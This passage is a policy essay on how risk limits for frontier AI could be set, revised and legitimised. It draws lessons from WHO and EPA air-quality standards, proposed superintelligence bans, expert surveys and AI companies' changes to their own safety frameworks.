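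There is some theoretical evidence that partial measures could help. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower, without delaying any new capability. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Even a 14 per cent risk would be far too high for a final goal.

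Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder. If governments could adjust the pace, they could go faster when security is good and slower when institutions are struggling. Leicht admits that nobody has yet settled what this would mean in practice.

### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban reply that steps are useful only if people know roughly where the danger begins. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 would not make the drive safe and the only sensible choice is to stop.

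In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would achieve much of that, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the magazine Reason. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

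A prohibition has no intermediate level at which a company can stop, and it does not require any government to endorse a number that looks like permission for harm. If every country enforced it, no rival could keep operating under a looser interim target. It also suits irreversible harms, because it does not rely on correcting mistakes afterwards.

The main weakness of a ban on self-improvement is that it is hard to define. Lorica asks whether it would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. A narrow definition would be easy to avoid, while a broad one would forbid much of what companies already do, an objection Reason raises against the Sanders bill in a headline. A ban would also delay medical and scientific benefits. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because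 authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

The waiting period partly solves the problem of definition. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but it is hard to say exactly when research reaches that point. An auditor can more easily check whether a company used a model within 60 days of training it. The drawback is that such a rule only slows the process and doesn't forbid it.

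Many who want a ban would also lift it eventually. Westover favours an international ban that lasts until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed. These plans also move in stages, but they begin with the strictest rule and loosen it as evidence of safety arrives, whereas WHO's interim targets become stricter over time. Starting strict is safer when harms are irreversible, because a mistake in the first step causes delay rather than deaths, apart from any deaths that the delayed benefits would have prevented.

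A government could also use both, as HSE does when it forbids risks above a fixed limit and requires employers to keep reducing those below it. It might ban publishing the weights of any model that fails the strictest target, and set limits on residual risk that fall over time for models that companies keep on their own servers and can still withdraw.

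## Who sets the level and how it is revised

Every AI limit worked out so far depends on someone's choice of a tolerable risk, a safety margin or a starting ceiling. Critics can object that whoever made the choice was biased or had no right to make it. Health bodies have handled both objections for decades, mostly by following a procedure that outsiders can check.

### Dividing the work

WHO split the work on its 2021 air quality guidelines among several groups. A steering group of WHO staff planned the project and picked the experts. A guideline development group chose the questions and later the guideline values, while a review team gathered and assessed the studies. Outside reviewers commented on the draft, and a standing committee had to approve the document before publication.

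The order of the work also limited bias. The development group chose the pollutants and the most important health outcomes in September 2016, discussed preliminary results in 2018 and 2019, and settled the values in 2020. A member who wanted a lenient limit could not easily have waited for the results and then argued for excluding some deaths. The group decided by consensus. If that failed, a decision needed the support of at least 90 per cent of the 26 members, so three dissenters could block a proposed value.

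All the experts declared their interests. WHO found no reason to exclude anyone and published a summary of the declarations. It invited 72 organisations to review its work, and 14 commented on the draft. They included Concawe, which does environmental research for Europe's oil refiners, and ClientEarth, a group of environmental lawyers.

The groups were not completely separate, since Gerard Hoek co-wrote the review of particles and deaths and also contributed to the working groups on method. An AI agency would find it at least as hard to keep its experts separate from the industry they assess. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a 13-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discloses that one author has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

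### How often to look again

WHO took 16 years to replace its 2005 air quality guidelines. It expects the current recommendations to remain valid for up to 10 years, and an advisory group set up in 2021 helps it watch for research that would justify an earlier update.

WHO can move much faster with a living guideline, in which a standing panel updates single recommendations as evidence arrives, without reopening the whole document. WHO used this format for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospitalization. The format suits fields such as AI, where one new study can change the answer within months, but it requires continuous work from the panel and its reviewers.

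The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to complete a "thorough review" of its air quality standards every five years, and lets it revise them sooner. An independent scientific committee recommends changes, and EPA must give reasons for any important departure from its advice (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). EPA has not always kept to the timetable. It set an annual PM2.5 limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2012 and did not finish the next review until December 2020.

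EPA may not weigh costs when it sets an air quality standard. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. States can consider costs later, when they plan how to meet the limit.

### The fight over 9 micrograms

In 2020, under President Trump, EPA kept the limit of 12 micrograms. Its scientific committee had split over whether the evidence justified a lower one. The head of the agency stressed the uncertainties and pointed out that average exposure across the main studies was 13.5 micrograms, above the existing limit. Nine months later, WHO recommended 5 micrograms, based on the lowest well-studied exposures instead of the averages.

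In 2021, President Biden's EPA reopened the question of whether the annual limit for fine particles in air, then 12 micrograms per cubic metre, was low enough. It also dismissed the scientific committee and appointed a largely new one. The agency wrote a supplement to its 2019 assessment to cover newer studies, rather than starting a full review. The new committee's members all agreed that 12 was too high. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 was enough. EPA chose 9 in March 2024.

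Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. The judges had heard the case but not yet decided it when President Trump returned to office. EPA first said it would write a replacement rule, which would have required it to consult the public and defend a different number. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the standard. The law firm Mitchell Williams quotes EPA as saying it "now confesses error". EPA argued that the supplement was not a thorough review and that it should have considered costs. If the court had agreed, the limit would have returned to 12 without EPA having to show that 12 protects health.

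The D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld EPA's 2024 fine particulate matter standard on 26 June 2026. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that the judges required a thorough review only for the five-yearly cycle, because requiring one for every revision would keep EPA from responding promptly to new science. They also held that EPA may not weigh costs when it revises a standard, just as it may not when it sets a new one.

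A limit has little effect until EPA names the areas that breach it, because only then must states plan how to comply. EPA missed its 7 February 2026 deadline for naming them, and 17 organisations sued in April, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*. In July, as Earthjustice's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* reports, a federal court in California gave the agency until 6 February 2027, almost three years after EPA adopted the limit.

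*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the limit of 9 was still in force on 17 November 2026. In October, EPA told the states how it would classify areas but added that it did not think the standard should be implemented. Some places near the limit may dispute their readings, because a common type of monitor may read too high.

Two petitions are before the Supreme Court. In one, published by the Kentucky Attorney General, the states argue that EPA may revise a standard only after a thorough review. In the other, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups also ask whether EPA must consider costs.

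The ruling may also help those who want a looser limit. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), points out that the current EPA can now reconsider the standard without a thorough review. The agency would still have to show that a higher limit protects public health, and defend its reasons in court.

### Whom experts would put in charge

Frontier AI has no body like WHO's development group or EPA's scientific committee. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts who should set thresholds for frontier AI (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The scores below are averages on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

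| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts most firmly rejected letting each company choose its own level, the arrangement closest to today's. They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. But they also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Including companies on the panel would invite both problems. WHO let industry associations comment on its draft as outside reviewers, but its development group chose the values.

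The experts wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and regular checks on whether models exceed them (1.41). They were neutral on average (0) about whether a company should be forbidden to release a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable.

These are the views of a particular group at one time. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and almost a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States. The survey also included no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results may make thresholds seem more widely accepted than they are.

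None of this measures how much risk the public would accept. The experts were neutral (−0.02) about basing limits on the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving. Schuett and colleagues also ran an open consultation, but its 45 participants chose to take part, so their views can't be taken as the public's. A useful survey would ask a representative sample about concrete choices, such as whether to accept an extra 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a severe epidemic in return for a stated medical benefit. People find such small probabilities hard to compare, so the answers would be a rough guide at best.

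### Building the evidence for later rules

In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to decide which risks to accept, with advice from research institutions. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so if it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act. The committee wants to close gaps such as the lack of mandatory incident reports and of legal powers to examine models and halt their deployment.

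The committee recommends combining five approaches: specific laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It asks the government to explain how these would work together and says regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

California has started by collecting evidence. The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the supporting evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have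 adopted similar frameworks.

The records could eventually show which safeguards fail and how often, which would help an agency estimate the share of misuse that gets past them. But companies that design their own practices may measure different things. WHO could not set a guideline value for ultrafine particles partly because researchers had measured them in incompatible ways. California could avoid this problem by specifying a common format for incident reports and test results. According to the Carnegie report, the state still has to decide how detailed company frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, and it needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

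### What a revisable AI level would need

Suppose a legislature tolerates an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly epidemic risk, as in the earlier example, and an agency calculates that safeguards may let through 8 per cent of misuse. The 0.1 is a value judgement, while the 8 per cent also depends on estimates that will go out of date. The agency should be able to update the 8 per cent without asking the legislature to reconsider the 0.1.

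The agency could name in advance the events that force a review, such as a serious incident or a laboratory trial whose confidence interval excludes the estimate in use. If it had assumed that 5 per cent of novices succeed with AI, and a new trial gave an interval from 8 to 15 per cent, a review would start regardless of who was in office. Without such triggers, officials who dislike the likely result can put off the review.

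Evidence also needs a maximum age, which the agency can derive from the pace of progress:

maximum age = largest acceptable gap in capability ÷ yearly gain in capability

The newest models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index have recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, if the agency accepts a gap of 7 points between the models it has tested and the newest ones, its test results expire after six months. With a five-year review cycle like that of the Clean Air Act, scores would rise by 70 points between reviews, more than the difference between Falcon-40B in 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

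The agency must also decide what happens when evidence expires. If the limit expired too, a company could escape it by delaying the next test. It would be safer to keep the limit in force and treat a model as untested until new results arrive. But evidence that a model is dangerous should stay valid until someone shows that the danger is gone.

The American case shows why the rules should also say who may loosen a limit. An agency could be allowed to tighten a limit quickly on partial evidence, but the change would lapse after a year unless a full review confirmed it. To loosen a limit, the agency would first need a full review and the published advice of an independent committee. Judges could check that it had followed these steps.

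Critics could fairly say that this favours strict limits even when they are wrong. Agencies sometimes need to loosen a limit, as WHO did in 2021 when it raised its guideline value for sulfur dioxide. The slower route for loosening limits must therefore remain usable, with a deadline for the agency's answer.

Finally, the agency should record which part of the calculation changed. Suppose it raises the share of misuse that safeguards may let through from 8 to 12.5 per cent. It could have reached the new figure in either of two ways:

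| What changed | Calculation | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence cuts the baseline risk from 0.3% to 0.2% | 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 4) = 12.5% | The agency, after expert review |
| The tolerable added risk rises from 0.1 to 0.15 points | 0.15 ÷ (0.3 × 4) = 12.5% | The legislature |

Developers would face the same requirement in both cases, but in the second the public would bear 50 per cent more added risk than before, and nobody could tell this from the new limit alone.

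### How companies have changed their own rules

AI companies revise their frameworks far more often than WHO or EPA revises a limit. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies could read the same research, so the difference probably reflects judgement more than evidence.

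In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its stricter security standard had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. Changing a rule so close to a release looks like fitting the rule to the model, even if the old wording was impractical. When the company dropped its unilateral promise on risk in February 2026, it cited competition, not new evidence that the risk was lower.

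Frequent revision also has advantages. Anthropic has twice rewritten a threshold for automated research that proved hard to apply, and a legislature might have taken years to do the same. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, an interval close to the maximum age calculated above. It also publishes a list of changes with new versions of its policy, so outsiders can see what changed.

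Under these frameworks, no one outside the company has to agree before it loosens a commitment. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change, but it does not require the state's approval. When EPA wanted to abandon its own rule in 2025, judges made it keep the limit, whereas a company can usually adopt a weaker framework as long as it still meets its legal duties.

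### Who has the right to choose

An expert in virology or machine learning has no special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with. This is the main objection to letting an expert body set an AI limit, and it applies even more strongly to letting a company set the limit for a model it profits from.

The usual reply is that experts can supply the evidence while elected politicians choose the level. Levy and Perl build this division into their two-stage certification scheme. For the epidemic example, experts could show a legislature what each choice would require:

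| Tolerable added risk per year | Share of misuse that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 17% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 92% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 99.2% |

WHO already leaves governments this kind of choice over cancer risk from drinking water.

In practice, politicians may avoid naming a number. Congress told EPA to protect public health and left the concentration to the agency. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this gave away Congress's power to make law. But EPA relied on the same words for a limit of 12 under one president and 9 under the next. If Congress had specified a tolerable risk, EPA would have had less room to change the limit with each administration, although officials could still have argued over the estimates.

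Evidence and values are also harder to separate than the reply implies. AI experts who chose between the average estimate of risk and the upper bound would be making a value judgement, as WHO's experts did when they counted any increase in deaths. A legislature that wants to control the level therefore also has to decide which estimate to use, or at least approve that choice before anyone calculates the result.

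A national government has a mandate only from its own voters, but an epidemic that began with help from an American model would also kill people in countries that had no say in the American risk limit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most frontier models. It is collecting evidence on a global convention that the UK could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).
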